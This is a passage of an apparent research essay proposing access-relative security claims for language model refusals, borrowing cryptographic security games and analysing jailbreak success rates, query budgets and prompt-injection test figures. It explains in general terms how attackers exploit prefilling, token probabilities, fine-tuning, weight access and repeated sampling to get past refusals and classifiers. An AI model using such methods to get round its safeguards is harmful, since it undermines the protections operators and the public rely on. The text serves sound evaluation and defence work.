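# Stating language model safety claims relative to the attacker's access

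## Security definitions in cryptography and safety claims about language models

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a great deal of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The companies behind them train the models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud, and a safety claim is a statement about how well the refusals hold up when somebody tries to get round them. Such claims are often a single word ("robust") or a single percentage, which means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do. A model may withstand an attacker who can only send text through a website and read the replies, but fail at once against one who can download the model and alter it. Other attackers can write the opening words of the model's reply, read the probabilities behind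 each word, or have the provider train the model further on examples they choose.

Cryptographers faced the same problem in the 1980s and addressed it with the security game, a fixed procedure in which an attacker with stated powers interacts with a system and either wins or loses. A security claim then bounds how often any attacker with those powers can win. Language model researchers have adopted parts of this approach, but they have no agreed ranking of attacker powers, and they use "black-box", their most common term for attacker access, to mean incompatible things.

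### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. The software that runs the model turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula,

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T),

where ℓ_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting, the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, and so on until the model produces a token that ends the reply. At temperature 1, a token whose logit is 3 higher than a rival's is about 20 times as likely as the rival. At temperature 0.5 it is about 400 times as likely. Because of the random draw, the same prompt can bring a refusal on one try and an answer on the next,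 so an attacker's success is a matter of probability even when nothing in the prompt changes.

In a chat product, the operator usually puts a system prompt before the user's first message, with standing instructions about the assistant's role and limits. The software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one sequence, with markers to show who wrote each part, and the model continues that sequence. Only training teaches the model to give the operator's part more weight than the user's.

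Refusals also come from training. After its first round of training, on general text, a model will continue nearly anything. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated attacks, names two methods that leading developers widely use to change this. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on pairs of requests and suitable replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect human judgements about which of several replies is better and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Both methods make harmful continuations less probable by changing the model's parameters, or weights, but the knowledge behind those continuations may well stay in the weights.

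Much of that tendency shows in the first few tokens. Wang and colleagues split the attacker's chance of success by how the reply opens. Let A stand for openings that lead towards an answer and B for openings that lead towards a refusal. Then

Pr(success) = Pr(A) · Pr(success | A) + Pr(B) · Pr(success | B).

They expect the term for B to be small in general, because a reply that begins with an apology seldom goes on to help. If they are right, an attacker gains a great deal from seeing the probabilities of the opening tokens or writing those tokens directly.

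Operators add further safeguards around the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of attacks and defences, uses "guardrails" for the policies, system messages, filters and classifiers that constrain a model while it runs. A classifier here is usually a smaller model that labels text as harmful or harmless. One may check the prompt before the main model reads it, and another may check the reply before the user sees it. Some operators also monitor accounts and close those that misuse the service. The model and these safeguards together form a safeguarded system, which must be treated separately from the bare model because anyone who downloads the weights gets none of the filters.

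### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input, or a method of making inputs, that leads a model to produce output its safeguards should have prevented. Wang and colleagues put this as an optimisation problem. For a harmful request Q and a target model f, the attacker looks for the prompt P that maximises

Pr[ E(f(P), Q) = 1 ],

where E is an evaluator, either a person or a text classifier, that returns 1 if the reply both answers Q and is harmful. The probability comes from the random draw of tokens. It is a clean definition of what the attacker wants. It puts no limit on the attacker, though, and it leaves everything that is hard about harm inside E.

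Researchers estimate this probability with the attack success rate. They take a list of harmful requests, run an attack on each, pass the replies to a judge and report the share that the judge marks as successes. Published tables usually print this rate next to the name of the attack, but Hong and colleagues argue that it describes the combination of target model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. They built a platform that records all five and ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, with 100 harmful requests and three automated judges.

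Their results give several reasons to distrust an attack success rate reported on its own. Some attacks disguise a request, for example in a cipher, and a weak model may fail to carry out the disguised task. The attack success rate is then low because the model is incompetent, and a more capable successor with the same refusal training could look less safe. Some defences turned a previously safe output into a harmful one. Hong and colleagues also had identical outputs judged again, changing only the description of the harmful behaviour given to the judge, and the measured success rate changed. Many attacks use an assistant model to write their prompts, and the choice of that model also affected the outcome.

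The number of tries matters just as much. Suppose an attack on a model succeeds with probability 5% on each try at a request, independently of the other tries. An experimenter who makes one try per request will report a success rate of about 5%. For the same model and attack, an experimenter who makes ten tries per request, and counts the request as broken if any of them works, will report about 40%, and one who makes a hundred will report over 99%.

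### Conflicting uses of "black-box"

Papers on jailbreaking nearly always mention the attacker's access, and the usual terms come from engineering. A white-box attacker can look inside the model and use its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only use the model from outside. The term "black-box" is imprecise because companies offer several kinds of outside access, some much more informative than others.

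Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Survive, I Must Defect*, define a black-box attacker as one who has no access to the parameters or logits and sees only the final text of the reply. Wang and colleagues' black-box attacker queries the model through a programming interface and receives the log probabilities of its most likely next tokens. They cite OpenAI's interface, which supplied these for up to 20 tokens. Hong and colleagues use "black-box" only for access to input and output, and call access to signals such as log probabilities "gray-box".

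This difference matters because an attacker who sees log probabilities can tell whether a small change to a prompt made a compliant opening slightly more likely, even when every reply is still a refusal. An attacker who sees only text sees the same refusal each time and learns far less. If a provider stopped returning log probabilities, the black-box attacker of Wang and colleagues would lose a main source of guidance, but the black-box attacker of Sun and colleagues would be unaffected. A reader who sees "robust to black-box attacks" in an abstract cannot tell whether the attacker had access to log probabilities.

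The terms for attacker access are hard to apply consistently, even in a careful survey. Hong and colleagues classify methods that manipulate log probabilities as black-box attacks, while noting that the setting is really gray-box. They classify malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the refusals away, as a white-box attack. Yet companies have sold fine-tuning as a remote service, where customers upload examples but have no direct access to the weights.

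Names that describe the access itself avoid most of this. With TEXT access, the attacker only sends prompts and reads the replies. With PREFILL the attacker also writes the first tokens of the reply, and with PROBS the attacker also sees token probabilities or logits. With TUNE the attacker submits training data, the provider fine-tunes the model on it, and the attacker queries the result. With WEIGHTS the attacker holds the parameters and can run, inspect and change them. These five labels are a convenience that no standards body or research community has adopted. In these terms, Sun and colleagues study a TEXT attacker, and Wang and colleagues study a closed model under TEXT and PROBS together.

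### How cryptographers state security

The literature on digital signatures had a similar problem in 1988. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) complained that authors had called schemes "secure" without saying against what kind of attack, and were not surprised that unforeseen attacks later broke them. They listed what an attacker might have access to and, separately, what might count as a break. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) made this separation into a general method in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, defining security by pairing a goal with an attack model. They credit the method to a suggestion by the cryptographer Moni Naor.

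A game-based security definition in cryptography describes a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger runs the system according to the rules and keeps its secrets. The attacker can be any algorithm within stated limits on computation. The rules may also give the attacker oracles, which are interfaces it can call without seeing how they produce their answers. A winning condition specifies what the attacker must achieve, and the advantage measures how much more often the attacker achieves it than a stated baseline, such as blind guessing.

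The word "game" has another sense in game theory, where every player has payoffs and picks moves to raise them. Sun and colleagues model jailbreaking as this kind of game, with a series of turns and payoffs for both the attacker and the model. The challenger in a cryptographic game has no payoffs and follows a fixed procedure, so the only question is whether an attacker can win against that procedure.

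### The encryption games

In public-key encryption, a receiver publishes one key and keeps a matching private key. Anyone can use the public key to turn a message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext, but only the holder of the private key should be able to turn it back. The standard definition of this requirement goes back to *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984). Its modern form, the chosen-plaintext game, works as follows.

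1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
3. The challenger tosses a coin in secret, encrypts m0 or m1 accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker says which message the ciphertext contains.

The name comes from the attacker's ability to encrypt any plaintext with the public key. Blind guessing is right half the time, so Bellare and colleagues define the advantage as 2 · Pr(correct guess) − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Cramer and Shoup (1998), in *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, instead use Pr(correct guess) − 1/2. An attacker who is right 75% of the time therefore has an advantage of 0.25 by their definition and 0.5 by that of Bellare and colleagues.

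Letting the attacker choose the messages and asking for only a single bit makes the attacker's task as easy as possible, so that failure is strong evidence of the scheme's security. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a scheme which passes such a test also has semantic security, meaning that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the eavesdropper could have computed without it. Shoup (1998), in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, gives an example of a scheme that fails. Alice sends her stockbroker one of three orders, to buy, sell or hold IBM shares. If a given message always produces the same ciphertext, as in the original form of the RSA system, an eavesdropper can identify the order without factoring a large number or recovering a key, by encrypting all three orders with the broker's public key and seeing which result matches.

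The attacker in this game only eavesdrops. In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker can also submit ciphertexts to a decryption oracle and receive the plaintexts. Bellare and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the non-adaptive version, sometimes called the lunchtime attack, the attacker loses the oracle before the challenge ciphertext arrives. In the adaptive version, the attacker keeps the oracle to the end and may submit anything except the challenge ciphertext, since decrypting it would let the attacker win against any scheme.

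ElGamal, a public-key scheme that rests on modular arithmetic, shows how much turns on the oracle. It works in a set G of numbers modulo a large prime p, all of them powers of one number g, so that multiplying or dividing two members of G gives another member. The private key is a random number z and the public key is h = g^z. To encrypt a message m from G, the sender picks a fresh random number r and sends the pair

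(u, e) = (g^r, h^r · m).

The receiver computes e / u^z. This returns m, because u^z and h^r are both equal to g^(rz).

The factor h^r masks the message. Cramer and Shoup explain that ElGamal is secure against an eavesdropper exactly when the Diffie-Hellman decision problem is hard. The problem is to decide, given g^x, g^y and a further element of G, whether that element is g^(xy) or unrelated to the other two. If no efficient algorithm can do this, replacing the mask with a random element of G would hardly change the attacker's behaviour, and a random mask hides the message perfectly. An attacker who does have an efficient algorithm can win the chosen-plaintext game by computing e / m0 and testing whether the result is the right mask for u and h. Cryptographers widely conjecture that the problem is hard in suitably chosen groups, and if they are right, ElGamal is secure against an eavesdropper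 in those groups.

An attacker with a decryption oracle can break the same scheme with one query. The attacker takes the challenge ciphertext (u, e) and submits (u, g · e), which the rules permit because the two ciphertexts differ. The oracle returns g · m, and the attacker divides by g to recover m.

The attack is easy to check with small numbers. Take p = 23, g = 4 and z = 3, so that h = 4³ = 18 modulo 23. To encrypt m = 9 with r = 5, the sender computes u = 4⁵ = 12 and a mask of 18⁵ = 3, and sends (12, 4), since 3 · 9 = 27 = 4 modulo 23. The attacker multiplies the second number by 4 and submits (12, 16). The oracle returns 13. Dividing 13 by 4 modulo 23 gives 9, the message. The attacker recovers it without learning z or solving the Diffie-Hellman decision problem, so the attack works however hard that problem is. The games use the same ElGamal scheme and differ only in the attacker's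 access.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that operators of servers running SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic, were very nearly decrypting messages for strangers. The servers did not reveal the decrypted text, but they reacted differently when it lacked the expected format, and an attacker could decrypt a message using only that yes-or-no signal. Shoup reports Bleichenbacher's estimate that this took between 300,000 and two million chosen ciphertexts per message, which was feasible at the time. Small changes to the protocol would have stopped the attack, but, as Shoup remarks, somebody would have had to suspect the weakness beforehand. A language model service can leak information in the same way. If its error message differs according to whether a filter or the model itself stopped a reply, the attacker has an extra oracle, even if the operator doesn't count it as one.

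Defending against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack was also feasible by then. Cramer and Shoup's 1998 scheme extends ElGamal with a check that rejects improperly formed ciphertexts. It requires roughly twice the computation of ElGamal and has a proof of security against this attack.

Bellare and colleagues compared such definitions. They combined two goals, secrecy and non-malleability, with three attack models to get six notions of security. For every pair of notions, they proved either an implication (any scheme that meets one also meets the other) or a separation (some scheme meets one and fails the other). ElGamal provides one such separation, provided the Diffie-Hellman decision problem is hard. Security against the adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack implies all the rest, but some of the weaker notions cannot be ranked against each other. Non-malleability means that an attacker cannot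 turn a ciphertext into another whose plaintext is related to the original. Non-malleability against an eavesdropper and secrecy against the lunchtime attack are separate notions, and neither implies the other. Security definitions therefore need not fall into a single order from weakest to strongest, and anyone who wants to rank the kinds of access to a language model in this way has to argue for the ranking.

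### The signature game and why it is closer to jailbreaking

In the encryption games, the attacker tries to learn something. A jailbreaker usually wants the model to produce something, such as a set of instructions, working malicious code, or text that the operator has forbidden. Cryptography's game for digital signatures is closer to this, because the attacker in it also tries to produce something.

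A signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In the game of Goldwasser and colleagues, the challenger generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker may request signatures on any messages, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by then producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. Because there is no coin to guess, the baseline is practically zero, and the advantage is the probability of winning.

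Goldwasser and colleagues rank the attacker's access in this setting from having only the public key, to having signatures on messages that somebody else chose, to the fully adaptive attack. They also rank the possible breaks. In a total break, the attacker computes the private key. In a universal forgery, the attacker finds a way to sign any message. A selective forgery is a signature on one message fixed in advance, and an existential forgery is a signature on at least one message, possibly a meaningless one.

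Michael Rabin's signature scheme shows why they kept the two rankings apart. The signer publishes n, the product of two secret primes, and signs a message by computing its square root modulo n. Against an attacker who only sees signatures on messages chosen by others, selective forgery is provably as hard as factoring n, as long as the possible messages are not too sparse among the numbers. An attacker who can choose the messages, however, can pick a random x and ask for a signature on x² modulo n. The signer, who does not know x, returns some square root y. Half of the time y is neither x nor −x, and then the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is one of the secret primes. This gives the attacker the private key, which is a total break.

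Jailbreaking has rough counterparts to these breaks. An attacker who wants an answer to one specific harmful request is like a selective forger. A red-teamer (a tester who plays the attacker) who reports any harmful output has shown something like an existential forgery, which Goldwasser and colleagues say may be "only a minor nuisance". A universal jailbreak, one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, resembles universal forgery. No theorem supports this analogy, but it discourages people from treating a single odd output as equivalent to a general-purpose bypass.

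The rule against copies also applies to language models. Goldwasser and colleagues do not count a signature as forged if the attacker obtained it from the signer. Similarly, an attacker who pastes forbidden instructions into a prompt and asks the model to repeat them gains nothing, even though the reply contains the forbidden text and a careless judge would count it as a success.

The analogy is imperfect because an exact public algorithm decides whether a signature is valid, while no such algorithm exists for harmfulness and the judges that researchers use instead disagree. The oracle's role also differs. The signer signs whatever the attacker requests, but those signatures do not count as forgeries, so the attacker has to construct a forgery alone. A jailbroken model produces the forbidden output itself. A game for language models therefore cannot exclude everything the oracle produced,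 and needs another way to separate real gains from copies.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military ciphers, stated in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Modern security definitions include the assumption that the attacker knows the system. In Goldwasser and Micali's definition, the eavesdropper knows the encryption algorithm, the set of possible messages and how likely each message is. In ElGamal encryption, everything is public except the private key z and the sender's random numbers.

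For a language model, the corresponding assumption is that the attacker knows what kind of refusal training and which filters the developer used, and what the system prompt says. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted using this knowledge. Many defences look strong against attacks that predate them, but this is weak evidence of security because, as Goldwasser and colleagues argued about signatures, the attack that breaks a scheme is likely to be one its designer did not have in mind.

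Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to language models, however, because it presupposes a key. The number z in ElGamal is short and random, its owner can replace it after a leak, and the security argument shows where secrecy depends on it. A language model has no such component. Its weights may be secret, but nobody chose them at random to keep the refusals in place, and a company cannot quickly replace them after a leak. An attacker who holds z can read every message encrypted to its owner, and cryptographers do not count this as a flaw in ElGamal because the security definition assumes that the attacker lacks z. A developer who publishes a model's weights and still claims that its refusals are robust is claiming security against an attacker from whom nothing is secret, which cryptographers do not claim for encryption schemes.

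### Asymptotic and concrete security

In both of Shoup's encryption games, security means that no "efficient" attacker guesses correctly with probability "significantly" above one half. Shoup warns that both quoted words are technical terms. In the asymptotic tradition, they are defined in terms of a security parameter k, roughly the length of the key. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k. Its advantage over one half is insignificant if it is negligible, meaning that for every constant c it eventually falls below 1/k^c and stays there. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible but 1/k^10 is not.

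A negligible function only has to become smaller than any inverse polynomial "eventually". At k = 50, the negligible function 2^(−k) is about 9 × 10^(−16), nearly ninety times larger than 1/k^10, which is about 10^(−17). It does not become the smaller of the two until k = 59. An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as keys grow and may give no guarantee for the key somebody is using today. The word "efficient" can be just as misleading. Shoup's example is the first public-key scheme with a proof of security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, which Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor presented in 1991. It runs in polynomial time, but by his rough calculation a single short message would take gigabytes to encrypt.

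Concrete security replaces the limits with numbers. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) quotes the classic definition by Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway for a cipher such as AES, the standard method for encrypting data with a shared secret key. They define the cipher's "insecurity" as the largest advantage any attacker can have in telling the cipher apart from a random rearrangement of its inputs, given at most q examples of inputs with their outputs and running time t. Insecurity is therefore a function of q and t, and one can evaluate it at a million examples and a year of computing. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway recalls that cryptographers used to associate proofs with asymptotic analysis and inefficient designs, and credits his work with Bellare for ending that association.

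Only the concrete form is of much use for language models. A released model is fixed and has no security parameter k to increase. Developers can train a larger model, but nobody has shown that an attacker's chances shrink at a known rate as models grow, so model size can't take the place of k. A safety claim can instead set limits on queries, computation and money, and bound how often any attacker within those limits succeeds against a named version of the system.

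Current practice falls furthest short of the cryptographic form in the range of attackers it covers. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway define insecurity as a maximum over all attackers within the budget, whereas an attack success rate comes from one attacker, or from the twenty that a team had time to run. If an attack succeeds on 3% of requests, the maximum at that budget and on those requests is about 3% or more, allowing for sampling error and mistakes by the judge, and it could be 90%. Cryptographers get upper bounds by reduction, which means showing how to turn any successful attacker on the scheme into an algorithm for a problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve, such as the decision Diffie-Hellman problem in the case of ElGamal. Refusal training has no such reduction, so a low measured rate may only mean that nobody in the experiment found a better attack.

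## A security game for language model safety

Machine learning researchers have used security games since about 2016, mostly to study privacy, meaning what an attacker can learn from a model about its training data. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the definitions from this literature in a common notation, using membership inference as its running example. In that game, the challenger trains a model on records drawn at random, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those records or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker also receives the model and guesses which kind of record it was given. The attacker's advantage is 2 · Pr(correct guess) − 1, as in the encryption games.

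Small changes to such a game can make its results misleading. In one published variant, the challenger draws the fresh record only from values absent from the training data. Suppose half of all records in the source are identical. The training data will almost certainly contain that common value, so the challenger will almost never offer it as fresh. An attacker can then be right about 75% of the time without looking at the model, by answering "training data" for the common value and "fresh" for anything else. Salem and colleagues conclude that no single privacy game is best for all purposes and advise researchers to build each game around a stated threat.

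### The game of Villa and colleagues

A jailbreaker has no hidden coin to guess, so a game for jailbreaking needs a different winning condition. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) provides one. It describes an AI system, which it calls an AIOracle, as two procedures. LEARN turns data into a model over r rounds, such as general training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The context is whatever the application adds to the prompt, such as a system prompt or a tool's output.

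A predicate φ decides whether a combination of prompt, context and result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ as a program. The game assumes a referee who knows whether each combination is acceptable.

A set called ATK holds the attacker's permissions, as four kinds of flag:

- **see_model** shows the attacker the model after a given learning round.
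- **inject_learn** lets the attacker replace the training data in a given round.
- **inject_infer** lets the attacker choose the context as well as the prompt.
- **black_box** lets the attacker query INFER before the final attempt.

The game then runs as follows.

1. The challenger starts with an empty model.
2. In each learning round, the challenger collects training data. The attacker sees the current model if see_model allows it, and proposes replacement data. The challenger uses the replacement if inject_learn covers that round, and otherwise ignores it. LEARN updates the model.
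3. After the last round, the challenger hands over the finished model if see_model covers it, and opens INFER to queries if black_box is in ATK.
4. The attacker submits one prompt and one context. Without inject_infer, the challenger swaps the context for an empty one.
5. The challenger runs INFER on this final submission.
6. The attacker loses if φ accepts the result. The attacker also loses if a second predicate, ψ, finds from the record of the game that the win was trivial. Otherwise the attacker wins.

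The predicate ψ is for excluding attacks that rely on control of the training data. For example, an attacker could train the model to say that elephants can fly, then ask whether they can and get a wrong answer. Villa and colleagues leave the exact rule open, saying only that it should depend on how the attacker changed the data and on the final exchange. If the attacker never changes the training data, ψ excludes nothing. So φ, which takes the prompt as input, has to exclude the attacker who pastes in forbidden text and asks for it back.

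Even without an attacker, a model will sometimes give unacceptable results, and the game should not credit these to the attacker. Villa and colleagues handle this with a property they call completeness. A system is p-complete if, for any efficient algorithm that picks a prompt and context without access to the model, the result is acceptable with probability at least p. The attacker's advantage is

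Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p),

and the system is secure to level ε, for a given ATK and ψ, if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε. If p is 0.95, for instance, an attacker who wins 8% of the time has an advantage of 3 percentage points.

This baseline works poorly for general-purpose models. The advantage can never exceed p, because no probability exceeds 1. The algorithm that picks the prompt may pick the worst one, and φ covers correctness, so a single question that the model nearly always gets wrong pushes p close to zero. A jailbreak written without querying the model has the same effect. The model then counts as secure against every attacker, because none can make it fail much more often than it does in the baseline. The definition is informative only when p is close to 1, which is plausible for a narrow system such as a spam filter but not for a chatbot that takes any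 question.

### What the four flags leave out

Villa and colleagues wanted one game to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. Broad flags suit that purpose but are too coarse for comparing kinds of access to a language model.

INFER has no input for the opening of the reply, so the game cannot distinguish an attacker with PREFILL from one with TEXT alone. (The paper uses "prefill" for the stage in which a model processes its input.) The game also lacks PROBS, since the black_box flag gives the attacker only finished results. Villa and colleagues say their games do not model "grey-box" knowledge, although their table of attacks lists it for both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Experimenters already treat some of these powers as separate. Hong and colleagues, for example, state in their threat model that their attackers can neither fine-tune the model nor prefill its replies. Salem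 and colleagues' privacy games also distinguish an oracle that returns a confidence for every label from one that returns only the top label, which is close to the difference between PROBS and TEXT.

An attacker with black_box, and with inject_learn for the last round, has access close to TUNE. However, this attacker submits data once, before making any queries, whereas a customer of a fine-tuning service can train a model, test it and train another.

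Under WEIGHTS, see_model gives the attacker the finished model to search for weaknesses, but the challenger still runs the original model on the final prompt. An attacker who retrains a private copy until it stops refusing, then gets a full set of dangerous instructions from it, has therefore not won the game. The game measures only how much seeing the weights helps someone attack the official copy, and releasing weights also carries other risks, including this kind of retraining.

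The game also has no query budget. The attacker can be any efficient algorithm, and only the final submission counts. If the best available prompt works 1% of the time, the attacker wins the game about 1% of the time, but a real attacker could send that prompt a hundred times and keep any harmful reply. The game similarly leaves out account rules, because INFER receives only one prompt and one context, without any record of earlier suspicious prompts from the same account.

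### A game with named access and a budget

A finer game can close these gaps. The version below is a construction for comparing access, not a published standard. It keeps the overall structure of Villa and colleagues' game and takes its query counter from Salem and colleagues.

1. **Setup.** The challenger fixes a version of the system, S, including the model, system prompt, filters and account rules, and tells the attacker how it works. The weights stay secret unless the access set includes WEIGHTS.
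2. **Request.** The challenger draws a harmful request, or a set of them, from a stated collection and gives it to the attacker.
3. **Access.** The attacker calls the oracles in the access set A, choosing each call after seeing the earlier answers. A counter charges every call, and the attacker's own computation, against the budget b. When the budget runs out, the oracles stop answering.
4. **Submission.** The attacker submits one or more outputs.
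5. **Win.** The attacker wins if the harm predicate H accepts the submission as a success on the request.

| Access | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker gets back |
|---|---|---|
| TEXT | A conversation | The reply, after any filters |
| PREFILL | A conversation and the first tokens of the reply | The rest of the reply |
| PROBS | A conversation | The reply, with probabilities or logits for possible next tokens |
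| TUNE | Training examples | Queries to a copy fine-tuned on them, if the provider accepts the examples |
| WEIGHTS | Nothing | The model's parameters |

The attacker submits outputs instead of a prompt, so a harmful reply counts no matter how many queries it took, and whether it came from the official service or an altered private copy. The choice of H is a large separate question and remains open here.

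An attacker could now submit a page from a textbook, so the baseline has to change. Salem and colleagues describe the ideal baseline as the success rate of an attacker who has prior knowledge but no access to the model. The equivalent for jailbreaking is the success rate G of an attacker with the same budget but no access to S. The advantage is Pr[win] − G, so an attacker who only copies public text has no advantage. Salem and colleagues also divide by 1 − G, so that a perfect attacker always scores 1. If attackers succeed 30% of the time with only a search engine and 40% when they also have the model, the plain advantage is 0.10 and the rescaled one is about 0.14.

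Estimating G means watching people attempt dangerous tasks without the model, which is expensive and sometimes unwise. A claim can avoid this by bounding Pr[win] itself, since the advantage is never larger. An access-relative claim then has this form:

*Against system version S, no attacker with access set A and budget b wins the game for harm predicate H with probability above ε.*

If any of the five terms is missing, a reader cannot tell what evidence would refute the claim.

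Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on synthetic examples using written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the latest version. No attack elicited answers to all eight target questions that were comparable in detail to those of an undefended model. The paper gives no bound on the probability of success, which the result would need to count as an access-relative claim.

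To see what a bound would look like, suppose the effort had come from 17 independent testers who each spent 100 hours and failed. If such a tester had a 16% chance of success, all 17 would fail only about 5% of the time. The result would therefore support the following claim at the usual 95% confidence level:

- **System version:** the final system in the paper, with its classifiers and the model they guard
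- **Access set:** TEXT
- **Budget:** 100 hours of one tester's work
- **Harm predicate:** one technique yields answers to all eight questions, comparable in detail to an undefended model's
- **Bound:** 16%, for testers like those in the study

The last phrase matters because a bound for one group of attackers may not hold for a more skilled group. Participants in the bounty programme also failed to find a technique that worked on all eight questions against an earlier, two-stage version of the classifiers. Expert testers outside the programme then found some, though Cunningham and colleagues say that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

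The choice of harm predicate can also change the verdict. In the same two-stage test, five attacks scored at least half as high as an undefended model on more than five of the eight questions. After 569,000 queries, the results had refuted a claim that no tester would do this, but not a claim that no tester would reach that score on all eight questions.

### What a budget does to a small probability

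Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a system fails once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of success. The chance rises to about 63% with 10,000 attempts and about 95% with 30,000. At a cent per attempt, 10,000 attempts cost $100. A first success takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance of success per attempt, but more than a third of attackers will not have succeeded by then, contrary to Villa and colleagues' suggestion that about 1/p prompts bring almost certain success.

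The same calculation also gives the failure rate needed to meet a security target. To limit an attacker with 10,000 attempts to a 1% chance of success, a developer needs a failure rate of about one in a million per attempt. Showing by testing, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than this takes about three million attempts with no successes.

Real attempts are not independent draws with a single success probability p, partly because requests differ in difficulty. If half the requests in a test have a success rate of 2 in 10,000 per attempt and the other half can never succeed, the average rate is still 1 in 10,000. But after 10,000 attempts per request, the attacker will have broken about 43% of the requests, not the 63% expected if every request had the average rate, and can never break more than 50%.

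Schaeffer and colleagues found a smoother version of this in data from attacks on several leading models with 159 harmful requests. On any single request, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the share of all requests still unbroken after k attempts fell much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b. If b is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve the unbroken share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this pattern appears only when the collection contains enough requests with success rates very near zero. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did not follow the pattern because the attack broke every request within the budget, so no hard requests remained.

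In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the decline follows a clean power law and finds that the exponent changes as attempts accumulate. His model, fitted to at most 100 variations of each prompt, predicted results at 10,000. He also splits the query budget into N variations of a prompt and M replies sampled from each. Sampling 10,000 variations once each is a different attack from sampling 100 variations 100 times each, even though both use 10,000 queries. In most of his experiments, he made the variations by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires WEIGHTS. He found the same structure in a check that changed characters in the prompt instead, which requires only TEXT, but the exact numbers may not carry over.

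At temperature 0, a model picks its most probable token every time, so repeating a prompt mostly repeats the reply, and a budget of 10,000 queries spent on one prompt may contain little more than one real attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sampled each request a hundred times with one fixed prompt at temperature 0. The replies differed only because of small irregularities in how the server grouped its work. The paper recommends reporting how many replies were distinct.

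Data on prompt injection show how inaccurate the simple formula can be. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. The goal differs from extracting harmful text, but the arithmetic is the same. Anthropic published several such results in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier model. The table's prediction assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the average chance of success.

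| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 67% of scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 per scenario | 66% of scenarios | 1 of 14 |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% doesn't describe any scenario.

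The formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success when requests differ, but it can underestimate that chance when the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts also make detection more likely, which works against the attacker. In all these cases, if no attempt succeeds with probability above p, whatever the attacker has learned by then, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most k · p. If p is one in 10,000, this bound is 10% for 1,000 attempts, but for 10,000 attempts it is 100%, which is uninformative. Because p must be an upper limit on the success probability of the best attempt the attacker could ever make, an average success rate from a test can't be used in its place.

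### The missing security parameter

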